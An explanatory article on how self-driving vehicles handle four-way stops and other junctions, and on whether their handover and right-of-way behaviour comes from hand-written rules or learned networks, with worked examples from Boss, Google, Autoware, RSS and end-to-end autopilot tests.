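# How self-driving vehicles hand control to humans at complex junctions, and whether the behaviour is hard-coded or learned

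## What a handover is, and what "hard-coded" and "learned" mean

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system, whose hardware and software perform the whole driving task while engaged, from watching the road to steering and braking. No such system can handle every road and event. When it reaches a limit, it can pass the driving, or a single driving decision, to a human. This transfer is called a handover. Junctions are hard for these systems because the right move often depends on what other people are about to do.

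Suppose a self-driving car pulls up at a four-way stop, a junction where vehicles from every direction must stop and then leave in order of arrival. A police officer is standing in the middle, waving traffic through out of turn. The car can drive on if its software can read the officer's signals, or it can ask the person in the driver's seat, if there is one, to take over. It can also ask a worker in a remote operations centre what to do, or stay stopped.

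### Who has to take over

The role that a car's designers gave the human determines which of these the car may rely on. The usual vocabulary for that role comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. J3016 describes systems without setting requirements for them, and defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 are enough to determine who deals with the police officer.

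At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that this driver must be ready to take over "with or without notice". She gave General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot as examples. The driver at the four-way stop therefore has to notice the officer and act, even if no warning sounds. A Level 2 system performs only part of the driving task, so strictly speaking it is not an automated driving system.

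At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may do other things but must respond when the system asks them to take over. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. Wendling went further, saying the vehicle must manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation before handing over. A Level 3 car may sometimes pull over by itself, but it cannot guarantee this. Wendling gave the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. If the person never responds, the vehicle may brake to a stop in its own path, which SAE International classes as a "failure mitigation strategy".

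At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to take over. The system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop unaided, and the car may have no steering wheel. Some designs let a willing passenger drive, but safety cannot depend on the passenger taking over.

An automation level applies to a feature while it is engaged, so the common phrase "a Level 3 car" is imprecise. A car with a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams may offer nothing above Level 2 in town, where the person at a four-way stop is therefore driving. The level also describes the role the design assigns to people, whatever they do in practice, so someone using a Level 2 feature is still the driver even while looking at a phone.

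The April 2021 edition of J3016 still appears to be the current one. ISO's technically equivalent *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is still sold in its first edition, and the British standards catalogue lists it as "Current, Under Review". A replacement is being prepared. An entry with the same title from the German standards body DIN dates the start of the successor project to August 2023, and in October 2025 ISO completed the stage that marks the 2021 text for revision.

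### The terms, at the junction

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed a system. One company might include four-way stops in daylight but exclude any junction where a person directs traffic, so its cars leave their domain when an officer steps in. Another company might include directed traffic, and its car could then be inside its domain but still fail to interpret the officer's wave. The boundary is also less sharp than the definition suggests. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines keeps driving through a short stretch where they have faded, but requests help when it later meets a longer one. The system must therefore have some criterion for how long a faded stretch it can accept.

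A trigger is the condition that makes the vehicle request help, request a takeover or stop. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, uses the word for circumstances that exceed what the system can handle (AVSC, 2023). The trigger might be the officer herself or something less direct, such as twenty seconds at the stop line without a usable path.

A takeover request is the signal that the person in the driver's seat must resume driving. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene". The time budget is the time between that signal and the moment when the person must be in control. If the car is travelling at a steady 50 km/h and first detects the officer from 60 metres away, it reaches her in a little over four seconds. If it brakes as it sounds the alert, the person has more time.

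In remote assistance, a distant human gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and the automated driving system carries out the manoeuvre. At the four-way stop, a worker might look through the car's cameras and report that the officer has waved its lane forward. A narrower form is the confirmation request, in which the vehicle proposes a decision and a remote human checks it. Motional, a robotaxi company, told US Senator Edward Markey in a 2026 letter that its vehicle stops and sends a proposed plan to an agent, who approves it or suggests another path. European Union law has a related role, the "remote intervention operator". The French transport directorate DGITM (2024) quotes the regulation as barring that person from driving the vehicle.

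In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Wendling's example was a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If a worker steers the car past with a joystick, that is remote driving and the system is Level 3. If the worker instead sends instructions for the car to carry out, that is assistance and the system is Level 4. At the junction, a remote driver would steer the car past the officer. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, cannot drive them remotely. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph, according to its reply to Markey, which his office published in the same file.

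The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The definition covers a wide range of stops. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) lists possible stopping places, including an active lane, a narrow or wide shoulder, a parking lot and the front of a hospital emergency department. The car at the four-way stop could meet the definition either by waiting behind the line or by pulling over beyond the junction, but these would affect the traffic behind it very differently.

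Last, a disengagement is the end of automated driving during a trip, whether the system or a human ends it. It includes the person in the driver's seat seeing the officer and grabbing the wheel. Advice from a remote worker doesn't count, because the system keeps driving, so a count of disengagements can leave out much of the help humans give.

### Where a written rule can sit

Driving software comes in two broad designs, which differ in where engineers can put a rule. In a modular stack, engineers divide the work into stages, and each stage passes its results to the next.

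Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the scene: a stop line, a sign, two waiting cars, a person standing in the road with one arm raised. Prediction estimates where the other cars and the person will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses what the self-driving car will do and the path it will follow. Control converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

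Engineers can add a rule at any stage. In perception, a rule can make the software assume there is a stop sign wherever the map records one, even if the cameras miss it. In prediction, a rule might say that a car will not yield if it has not slowed by a certain distance. Rules for taking turns at the four-way stop fit most naturally in planning, and a rule in control can limit how hard the car brakes. Any of these stages can also contain a trained network, so engineers may have written much or little of a "modular" system by hand.

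An end-to-end system is trained as one network, from sensor data to a planned path or to steering and speed. It may still have recognisable internal stages, but training adjusts them together to improve the final driving output. There is no separate planning module in which an engineer could write "wait for the car that arrived first". Hard-coded rules can still surround the network. One rule might prevent the system from engaging outside its operational design domain. Another might reject any planned path that crosses a stop line before the car has stopped, which would make the stop hard-coded even though the network's driving is learned. A separate emergency brake might then override the network's commands.

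### Hard-coded, learned, and the usual mixture

A hard-coded rule is a behaviour that an engineer wrote as an explicit condition or number. A learned policy is a mapping from what the vehicle senses to what it does, set by training on data. An engineer can change a hard-coded rule by editing a file, for example by replacing a 3 with a 5, but to change a learned policy she has to collect examples and train the network again.

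A number that an engineer chose after studying thousands of recordings is still hard-coded, because she can edit it directly. Engineers also decide what a learned policy's training rewards, but they don't write down the resulting behaviour. A learned policy doesn't necessarily keep learning as the car drives, and can stay exactly the same from one software release to the next.

A common arrangement is a written rule that acts on a learned input, such as "stop if the network detects a stop sign". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives each camera image a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a stop sign, and the rule stops the car when the score exceeds 0.8 in three consecutive images. An engineer wrote the rule, including the threshold and the number of images, but the network learned to produce the score through training. If a branch covers half the sign and the score never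 rises above 0.6, the car drives through even though the rule works as written.

The engineer can lower the threshold to 0.5 in a minute, and the car will then stop for this sign, but it may also stop for a picture of a stop sign on the side of a van. Alternatively, she can leave the rule alone and retrain the network on partly hidden signs. The car's stopping is only partly hard-coded, because the rule relies on a network that learned to recognise signs.

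The rule for the police officer depends on more steps. "Obey an officer's signal before the sign" is short, but the software has to recognise that the person is an officer and then work out what the gesture means. If one network recognises the officer in 95 per cent of cases, and a second reads the gesture correctly in 90 per cent of those, the rule receives the right input 85.5 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.90), and even a flawless rule cannot make up for the rest. These figures are also invented, but the multiplication holds for any such chain.

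### Driving the junction and asking for help

How a car drives through a junction and what makes it ask for help are separate questions.

Suppose an end-to-end network drives a car through the four-way stop, and a hand-written timer sends a request to a remote worker if the car has stood at the line for twenty seconds. The driving is learned and the trigger is hard-coded. The timer works well when the car hesitates, but it does nothing if the network treats the officer as a pedestrian and drives on after two seconds, against her signal.

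In the reverse arrangement, written turn-taking rules drive the car, and the handover trigger is learned: a network trained on recordings of earlier trips estimates how likely it is that a human would have had to step in. The network may detect an odd scene that no engineer thought to list. But it may also give a low estimate for the officer because few of the recordings included one, and the car then follows its turn-taking rules instead of her instructions.

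A car may also request help when it isn't stuck. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told Markey in its reply that its vehicles contact a remote worker in ambiguous situations even when the system could confidently proceed. If that is accurate, Waymo sets the trigger to go off before the driving software reaches its limit, so a request is poor evidence of what the software could have done alone.

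Better driving can change the requests even if the trigger stays the same. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022, and that the share has since fallen to about 6 per cent because its cars got better at lane changes and avoidance. These are shares of all requests, so they do not show whether Motional's cars now request help less often overall. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. None of the companies' letters explained whether an engineer had written the trigger or training had produced it, but Markey had not asked about that.

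## Programming a car to take its turn at a four-way stop

In the United States, the first vehicle to reach a four-way stop goes first, and if two arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. An engineer can write this as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and switches between them when a stated condition comes true. A bare version could look like this:

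```
APPROACH  brake for the stop line
          stationary at the line               -> STOP
STOP      stand still for STOP_TIME            -> WAIT
WAIT      this car is first in the order
            and the junction is clear          -> GO
          nobody has moved for WAIT_LIMIT      -> CREEP
CREEP     roll forward at CREEP_SPEED
          another car starts to enter          -> WAIT
          the others stay where they are       -> GO
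GO        cross the junction

In every state: when any car reaches its stop line, record the time.
Order: the earlier arrival goes first. If two arrivals are within
TIE_TOLERANCE of each other, the car on the right goes first.
```

The engineer chooses a number for each of the words in capitals. She needs a tie tolerance because drivers who stop a fifth of a second apart will feel they arrived together, and because the car's sensors cannot time arrivals exactly. Suppose she sets the tolerance to 0.5 seconds and four cars arrive as follows (the numbers are invented).

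| Car coming from the | Reaches its line at | Has on its right the car from the |
|---|---|---|
| north | 0.0 s | west |
| east | 0.3 s | north |
| south | 2.1 s | east |
| west | 2.4 s | south |

A car coming from the north faces south, so the west arm is on its right. The north and east cars arrive 0.3 seconds apart, which counts as a tie, and the east car yields because the north car is on its right. The south and west cars also tie, and the west car yields. The south car stopped 1.8 seconds after the east car, well outside the tolerance for a tie, so the full order is north, east, south, west. This happens to match the order of arrival, but the north car would still go first if it and the east car had swapped times.

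If all four cars arrive at the same moment, north must yield to west, west to south, south to east, and east to north. Every car must wait for another, so the rule doesn't determine which goes first. Human drivers resolve this by waving or edging forward, but a program that contained only the two traffic rules would wait forever.

Three cars can also get stuck. Suppose the north car arrives at 0.0 seconds, the west car at 0.4 and the south car at 0.8. North ties with west and yields to it, and west ties with south and yields to it. South yields to north because it arrived more than half a second later, so each car is waiting for another. The half-second tolerance causes this deadlock, since without it the cars would go in order of arrival.

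The wait limit and the creeping state are meant to break such loops. But if four cars run the same software with a three-second limit, they all set off together, detect one another moving and stop again. Adding a random delay makes it likely that one car moves before the rest. Creeping helps more with human drivers, who can see that the car is taking its turn. At walking pace, the car can still stop almost at once if one of them goes first.

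### Boss and the 2007 Urban Challenge

Engineers had working programs for taking turns at a four-way stop by November 2007, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless vehicles shared a closed course with one another and human-driven cars, and the rules required them to respect precedence at junctions. Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, won the competition.

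Boss's engineers could not rely on tracking each vehicle from arrival to departure, because vehicles flickered in and out of the sensor data and one vehicle could show up as several small objects. So they drew a polygon around each stop line that reached 3 metres back along the lane, with 1 metre of padding on all sides. When the front bumper of any vehicle, including Boss, entered an empty polygon, the software recorded the time, which set the vehicle's place in the queue. It also kept the time of the latest detection, so that a car that briefly vanished from the data did not lose its place.

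The size of the polygon was a compromise. A larger one tolerated noisier position estimates, but it could make the system treat two cars that followed each other closely as one and assign the first car's arrival time to the second.

To break ties, the engineers had the software treat cars to Boss's right as having arrived slightly earlier than they did, and cars to its left as slightly later. An adjustment of half a second worked well in trials. The software then sorted the adjusted times, and Boss could go when its own stop line was first in the list and the junction was empty. A sorted list always has a first entry, so the three-car loop above cannot arise within one car's calculation. Four copies of Boss arriving together would still have been stuck, because each would have put the car on its right first in its own list.

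With nobody on board to take over, Boss needed written rules for getting unstuck. If it had precedence but another vehicle blocked its way out of the junction, it waited 15 seconds and then looked for another route. If there was none, it presumed the vehicle had broken down and planned a path around it. After repeated failures, Boss made riskier attempts, and eventually tried to reach goals outside the junction and off the road. A separate check, meant for situations the engineers had not foreseen, gave Boss a random nearby goal if it had moved less than a metre in five minutes. On a public road, a company would want the car to request human help long before that point.

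### The car that waited for everyone to stop

Human drivers are less orderly on public roads than on a closed course, and this caused trouble for one of Google's test cars. *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem* (Richtel and Dougherty, 2015), a New York Times article that also ran in The Irish Times as *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, reports that the car could not get through a four-way stop. Its software worked as written, but the car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward to gain an advantage.

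The stall happened in a test in 2009, although the article appeared in September 2015. By October 2011, Chris Urmson, who had come to Google from the Boss team, was describing a remedy. The car yielded according to the road rules, but if the other drivers did not yield in return, it advanced a little to show its intention. He said a robot car could not drive in the real world without such behaviour. In 2015, The Irish Times reported much the same account from a Google spokeswoman, Courtney Hohne, who said the program let the car inch forward to assert its turn while it looked for signs that the others were letting it go.

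Fortune (2015) described the creeping as part of a wider effort to make Google's cars drive more like people. Urmson had said that summer that the prototypes were "a little more cautious than they need to be". Human drivers had rear-ended the cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, and Fortune suggested over-cautious driving as a possible cause but did not show that it was one.

Creeping works only if the car can interpret how other road users respond. The Robot Report quoted a cyclist who met one of Google's cars while balancing on his bike without putting a foot down. Three times, the car inched forward, he shifted his weight to stay upright, and the car stopped. By then it was not even halfway across. He saw the testers laughing and apparently typing code to deal with the situation.

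Some people would change the law instead. Alain Kornhauser of Princeton University argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws* that a stop sign exists to make drivers look both ways, and that a car with sensors on all sides can detect within a twentieth of a second whether anything is coming. He therefore saw no reason to make it stop completely. US law still requires the stop, and Tesla has had to recall software that let its cars roll through stop signs.

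### Reading the rules in Autoware

Companies keep most of their self-driving software secret, but anyone can read the rules in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its planning software handles a stop sign in two parts.

Autoware's *Stop Line* describes code that takes the position of the line from the map and stops the car just before it. The code has three states: approaching, stopped and start. Once the car has stood still for a set number of seconds, the code lets it move again. If a car halts 0.3 metres short of its stopping point but needs 0.5 metres to stop again once it moves, it would overshoot by trying to close the gap. The code therefore treats a car within a set distance of the line as having stopped there.

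Autoware's *Intersection* describes the second part, as it stood in April 2024. The module finds the lanes that conflict with the car's path and predicts when each vehicle on them will cross that path. It then adds a time margin before and after. Suppose a van will reach the crossing point in 6 seconds and both margins are 2 seconds. The module makes the car stop if its planned speed would put it at that point between 4 and 8 seconds from now. These numbers are also invented, since the documentation gives the names and units of the settings but no values. The module switches to "stop" immediately, but it switches to "go" only after the crossing has looked safe for a set time, so that the car doesn't keep stopping and starting.

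None of the nine behaviours in the module's decision table depends on who arrived first. Priority comes from tags that map-makers attach to lanes, and they have to set these by hand where there are no traffic lights. Autoware still required such tags in August 2026. A tag can record that a side road yields to a main road, but not that whoever came second yields, because the order of arrival changes from minute to minute. As documented, an Autoware car at a four-way stop makes its legal stop and then looks for a gap, rather than keeping a place in a queue as Boss did.

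Looking for a gap can also lead to a standoff. If another vehicle has stopped within a set distance of the point where the two paths cross, Autoware classes it as yielding, but the module still stops the car. If that distance were long enough to reach the other vehicle's stop line, the two cars would wait for each other.

Autoware's *Intersection* module also has a point of no return, which an older version places one braking distance before the conflicting lanes. That distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the maximum deceleration, so a car moving at 5 m/s that can brake at 2.5 m/s² needs 5 metres. In the 2024 version, once the module has judged it safe to go and the car has passed both its stop line and this point, the module generally lets it continue without further collision checks, so that it does not brake in the middle of the junction. The developers concede in a to-do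 note that limits on sensor range and speed tracking make a perfectly safe decision in advance almost impossible, since another vehicle can accelerate more than expected or appear suddenly.

### Right of way as a set of equations

Rules like these come from an engineer's judgement and from trials. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to try to prove that a car following such rules would never cause a crash. They did not try to guarantee that the car would never be in one, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot prevent others from hitting it.

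RSS starts from five rules:

1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, and never force it.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing a different one.

The work lies in turning these sentences into mathematics, and the first rule is the simplest case. Imagine two cars in one lane, and suppose the front one brakes as hard as it ever will. During its response time, the rear car may at worst still be accelerating, and only then does it brake. The gap has to cover the distance the rear car travels in both phases, minus the distance the front car travels while stopping:

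```
d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

v_r, v_f   speeds of the rear and front cars
ρ          response time of the rear car
a          hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
b_min      braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards
b_max      hardest braking that the front car will use
(if the result is negative, d_min is 0)
```

One car is following another, both at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and it then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car travels 7.25 metres before braking and 28.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 12.25 metres, so the safe gap is about 23.1 metres. When the gap falls below this, the rear car has 0.5 seconds to react and must then brake at 4 m/s²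 or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the one in front.

The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and does not reverse. If an engineer removed the braking limit by letting b_max grow without bound, the last term would vanish and the safe gap would rise to 35.4 metres, as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that ordinary traffic cannot flow without such limits, and they want regulators to set the values. These values are therefore hard-coded assumptions about how other people drive. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the method, states more generally that a rule guarantees that the car itself acts responsibly, and the proof of safety assumes that the other vehicles do too.

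The third rule means that a car whose turn it is must still not drive into one that has gone early. In *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*, Wang, Fernandez and Stiller worked out safety conditions for junctions without traffic lights. A car that has to yield is safe if it can still stop before the conflict zone, the area where the two vehicles' paths cross. It is also safe if the other vehicle is far enough away to stop with gentle braking, or if the car can leave the zone at least half a second before the other vehicle could get there at full acceleration. If the self-driving car needs 4 seconds to clear the zone and the other vehicle could arrive in 4.3, the 0.3-second margin is too short and the car has to wait.

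A margin of zero would be safe in theory but might frighten the other driver, so Wang and colleagues measured 4,057 crossings in recorded traffic. The driver left more than half a second in 81.4 per cent of them and more than one second in 61.6 per cent. The researchers chose half a second because most drivers evidently found it acceptable.

Hidden traffic is harder to program for because the car has to allow for vehicles it cannot detect. If a parked lorry blocks the view, an engineer has to assume how fast a vehicle behind it might be going. The older Autoware page has two settings for this, both named after RSS, which cover the hidden vehicle's top speed and its braking. Pessimistic assumptions can leave the car waiting indefinitely. Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues describe how a shuttle bus with a very poor view may never find a safe moment to go if it must always expect someone to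 emerge at the highest permitted speed.

The remedy is again to creep forward. Wang and colleagues add an action they call "squeeze", in which the car advances at about 1 m/s, even into the conflict zone, until it has a better view. They judge this safe under RSS, although the car may then be in the zone without meeting any of the conditions above. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which translates RSS into formal logic, leaves out the fourth rule, on limited visibility, and the rule on avoiding accidents as "currently too vague for formalization".

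### Wrong inputs and missing rules

Written rules make faults easier to trace, because an engineer can find the line of code that kept the car waiting. Autoware's *Intersection design*, an earlier description of the junction code, gives ease of design as the reason for using rules. Developers can also add or remove whole Autoware modules, such as the one for junctions.

Rules that people can read may still be wrong. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested Autoware, Baidu's open-source system Apollo and two other autopilots in simulation. The vehicles' positions and speeds were finely tuned so that the car started each test with only just enough room to act safely. All four systems had serious defects, including accidents, software failures and breaches of traffic rules. Random simulation would probably have missed them, and a person reading the code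 might miss them too, since a fault may appear only at one combination of distance and speed.

Software with correct rules can also get the order wrong if its inputs are wrong. In the table at the start of this section, suppose a self-driving car is waiting on the east arm when a passing truck hides the north car. If the software detects the north car again at 2.6 seconds and records it as a new vehicle, the north car drops from first place to last, and the software gives the self-driving car the first turn. A patent titled *Precedence determination at multi-way stops* describes software that compares each vehicle that appears with those that have recently vanished. If one matches, the vehicle keeps its earliest time of appearance. The match is an estimate, and if it is wrong, a newly arrived vehicle gets another vehicle's turn.

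The state machine does not account for gestures. *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* reported that Google's software could detect a stop sign in a crossing guard's hand and a cyclist signalling a turn. Each of these signals needs its own rule, as does a police officer's wave. Drivers also use eye contact to settle whose turn it is, and John Lee, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin, asked in The Irish Times where an autonomous vehicle's eyes were. Autoware's design lets a remote operator override the module's decision to stop or go.

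RSS includes rules for avoiding collisions with drivers who jump the queue, but not for how long the car should let them go ahead. A car that always gives way may wait at the line through a whole rush hour, but one that insists on its turn too soon frightens people. Donald Norman of the University of California, San Diego, told the New York Times that such cars have to become aggressive "in the right amount", and that this amount depends on the culture. An engineer who relies on written rules would have to reset the wait limit and creeping speed for each city.

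## Training a car to drive junctions from data

A company can record how people in each city drive and train a network to copy them, instead of resetting a wait limit and a creeping speed for each city. This is called imitation learning, or behaviour cloning. The other main method is reinforcement learning, in which a network practises in a simulator and is trained towards whatever behaviour earns the most points.

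### Copying recorded drivers

For each recorded moment, an engineer stores what the car sensed and what the human driver did, such as the speed the driver chose. The network receives the same sensor data and produces an action of its own. A loss function measures how far the network's actions are from the drivers'. A common choice is the mean squared error:

```
L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ( a_i − π_θ(s_i) )²

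N          number of recorded moments
s_i, a_i   what the car sensed at moment i, and what the driver did
θ          the adjustable numbers inside the network
π_θ(s_i)   the action that the network produces
```

The training program calculates how a small change to each number in θ would affect the loss. It adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of recordings. The program contains no rule for stop signs, so the network brakes at them only because the recorded drivers did.

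Those drivers don't always obey the sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of them stop fully and 60 per cent roll through at 5 mph. If the network predicts a speed v, its average squared error is 0.4·v² + 0.6·(v − 5)². The error is 15 for a full stop, 10 for 5 mph and 6 for 3 mph, which is the minimum. The network therefore learns to cross the line at 3 mph, which is still illegal and which none of the drivers did.

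The network averages only across moments it cannot tell apart. If drivers stopped when a car was approaching from the side and rolled through when the road was empty, the network could learn to do the same.

One remedy is to remove the drivers who rolled from the training data. The network then predicts 0 mph, and the stop is still a learned behaviour. But the engineer needs a filter that can distinguish a stop from a slow roll in noisy data. If the filter misses one roller in ten, 6 rolls remain for every 40 stops, and the network predicts about 0.65 mph, so the car never quite stops. Filtering also discards anything else those drivers did well at the junction.

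Another remedy is to have the network give a probability to each of several actions. Training then penalises it for giving a low probability to what the driver did, and the penalty is lowest when it gives 0.4 to a full stop and 0.6 to a 5 mph roll. This removes the 3 mph compromise, but the software still has to choose one of the options. If it always takes the likelier one, the car rolls through every time, and if it picks at random according to the probabilities, the car stops at 40 per cent of signs. If an engineer adds a rule that only options with a full stop are allowed at a stop sign, the car always stops, provided the network recognises the sign and offers such an option.

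Waiting causes a different problem because nearly all the examples recorded during a stop show the car staying still. At ten recordings a second, a three-second stop produces about 30 examples. A network can get a low loss by learning that a stopped car stays stopped, and it may then keep waiting at the line after the road has cleared.

Small errors also build up. During training, each new moment comes from the human's drive, even if the network did badly on the last one, but on the road the network has to continue from wherever it has put the car. If it stops a metre too far forward, with the bumper in the path of crossing traffic, its training data may contain few examples of how to recover, because the human drivers seldom stopped there.

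### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, engineers describe the junction as a state, which might hold the positions and speeds of all detected vehicles and the parts of the road that the car cannot see. The actions might be to wait, creep or go. After each action, the simulator moves everything forward by a fraction of a second and returns a reward, which is a number of points. Over many attempts, the network learns to estimate the value of each action:

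```
Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s', a') ]

r          reward for taking action a in state s
s', a'     the next state, and the actions available there
γ          a number just below 1, so that later rewards count slightly less
```

The car takes the action with the highest value.

An engineer writes the rewards by hand, and they determine how much risk the car accepts to save time. Suppose the car gets 10 points for crossing, loses 1,000 for a crash and loses 1 for each second it waits (these numbers are again invented, and γ is left out). Going now, with a 0.5 per cent chance of a crash, is worth 4.95 points on average. Waiting three seconds for a gap with a 0.1 per cent chance is worth 5.99 points, so the car waits. If the later gap carried a 0.3 per cent chance, waiting would be worth 3.97 points and the car would go now.

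With these rewards, the car accepts an added crash risk of roughly one in a thousand to save one second, which is far too high for a real road. Raising the crash penalty to a million points reduces this to about one in a million, but the network must then distinguish between risks so small that the simulator has to run an enormous number of crossings for them to show up. Wang and colleagues at Karlsruhe add that the reward can depend heavily on the developer's preferences, and that policies trained this way are hard to explain and to transfer from simulation to the road.

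In an early study of hidden traffic, *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele and colleagues (2018) trained networks in a simulator to cross junctions that had no traffic signals. They compared the networks with a common hand-written rule based on the predicted time to a collision. On several of the tests, the networks got across more often and faster than the rule did. Where something blocked the view, a network could learn to creep forward for a better look before crossing, which engineers had been programming by hand. The networks had only a limited ability to handle junctions unlike those in training.

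Waymo's researchers then combined the two methods. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, using both imitation and simple safety rewards. In tests, again in simulation, imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding the rewards cut failures in the hardest situations by more than 38 per cent.

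*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple (2025), describes a driving policy trained without human recordings. Copies of the policy drove among each other for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The trained policy outperformed earlier systems on three benchmarks, some of them built from recorded human traffic. It averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents, but this figure leaves out errors from cameras and other sensors because the simulator supplied the positions of other vehicles directly.

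Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a network that produces a short written reason along with each planned path. It first learns from recorded human driving and then from rewards, including one for matching the path to the reason. In January 2026, Nvidia released a version that other developers can use to train the smaller networks that run in cars. The written reason might help an engineer find a fault, but a network can produce a plausible reason that did not cause its choice.

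### What companies say they run

Tesla moved furthest from hand-written rules. In its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers widely in early 2024, the company said that a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Version 13 followed in late 2024 and version 14 in October 2025. That month Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described a network that produces driving commands directly from camera images and other data.

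The release notes do not list the rules that remain. Some software outside the driving network must still determine when drivers may engage the feature and when to warn them for not paying attention, but this doesn't show whether anything checks the network's decision to enter a junction.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more divided design, in which one part of the foundation model, a large network that serves many driving tasks, combines data from cameras, lidar and radar for quick reactions. Another part, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a further network that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, which a separate validation layer then checks. Waymo has said little about how much of this layer is written code, so we can't assume it is hard-coded just because it is separate.

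Nvidia is more explicit about the system it supplies to Mercedes-Benz. It describes an end-to-end network that does the main driving and a "classical" safety stack that runs in parallel and sets limits on the network. All these accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot inspect the software.

In open research systems, it is possible to see which parts are learned and which are hard-coded. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes the designs of InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. MILE's network produces steering and acceleration directly. In the other three, a network produces a path, and a conventional controller converts that path into steering and speed, using a short formula that corrects deviations from it.

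InterFuser also has a safety module, which adjusts the planned speed by solving equations about nearby vehicles and where they might move. It is therefore a hybrid, even though researchers classify it as end-to-end.

Finding even a simple property of a learned system may require an experiment. To find each autopilot's braking distance, Li and colleagues placed an obstacle in front of the car and moved it back until the car stopped in time. From 4 m/s, the three systems with a conventional controller needed 1.9 metres and MILE needed 2.4 metres. In most modular systems, the researchers could derive the braking distance from explicit functions in the software.

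### Four learned autopilots at the edge of safety

Li and colleagues extended the earlier simulation study of Autoware, Apollo and two other modular autopilots. As in that study, the car always had a safe option in their tests, so the researchers could attribute any crash to the autopilot.

At a junction with a yield sign, the car can either stop before the conflict zone or cross first. Crossing first is safe if the car can clear the zone before the other vehicle arrives:

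```
v_other · t_clear ≤ x_other

v_other    speed of the other vehicle, set to the speed limit
t_clear    time the car needs to reach and leave the zone
x_other    distance of the other vehicle from the zone
```

If the car needs 4.8 seconds and the other vehicle is travelling at 5 m/s, the other vehicle must be at least 24 metres away. The car also needs room to stop on the far side. The researchers concentrated on distances near such thresholds, where the right decision changes from waiting to going.

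The tests covered merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing as a traffic light turned yellow. The conflict zone at the crossings was 20 metres long. The light stayed yellow for 3 seconds, then all directions had a red light for 2 seconds. Each case was run five times because the simulator could produce slightly different sensor data from the same starting point.

All four autopilots had safety problems, including crashes, traffic violations, unplanned route changes and driving off the road. InterFuser's results at the yield sign are the most striking. In one set of tests, it started from rest at the edge of the conflict zone, so it only had to stay there whenever the other vehicle was too close.

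| Distance of the other vehicle from the zone | What InterFuser did, with some free road beyond the junction |
|---|---|
| 0 or 2.5 m | Moved into the zone, and most runs ended in a crash |
| 5, 10 or 15 m | Entered in every run, so that both vehicles were in the zone together |
| 20 to 25 m | Crossed safely in some runs and shared the zone in others |
| 30 to 40 m | Crossed safely in every run |

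When a stationary vehicle stood immediately beyond the junction, InterFuser drove in and got stuck, blocking the other vehicle's path. It did this in every run where the other vehicle started at least 5 metres away. A human driver would recognise that entering a junction without a clear exit is a mistake, and an engineer could write a one-line rule against it.

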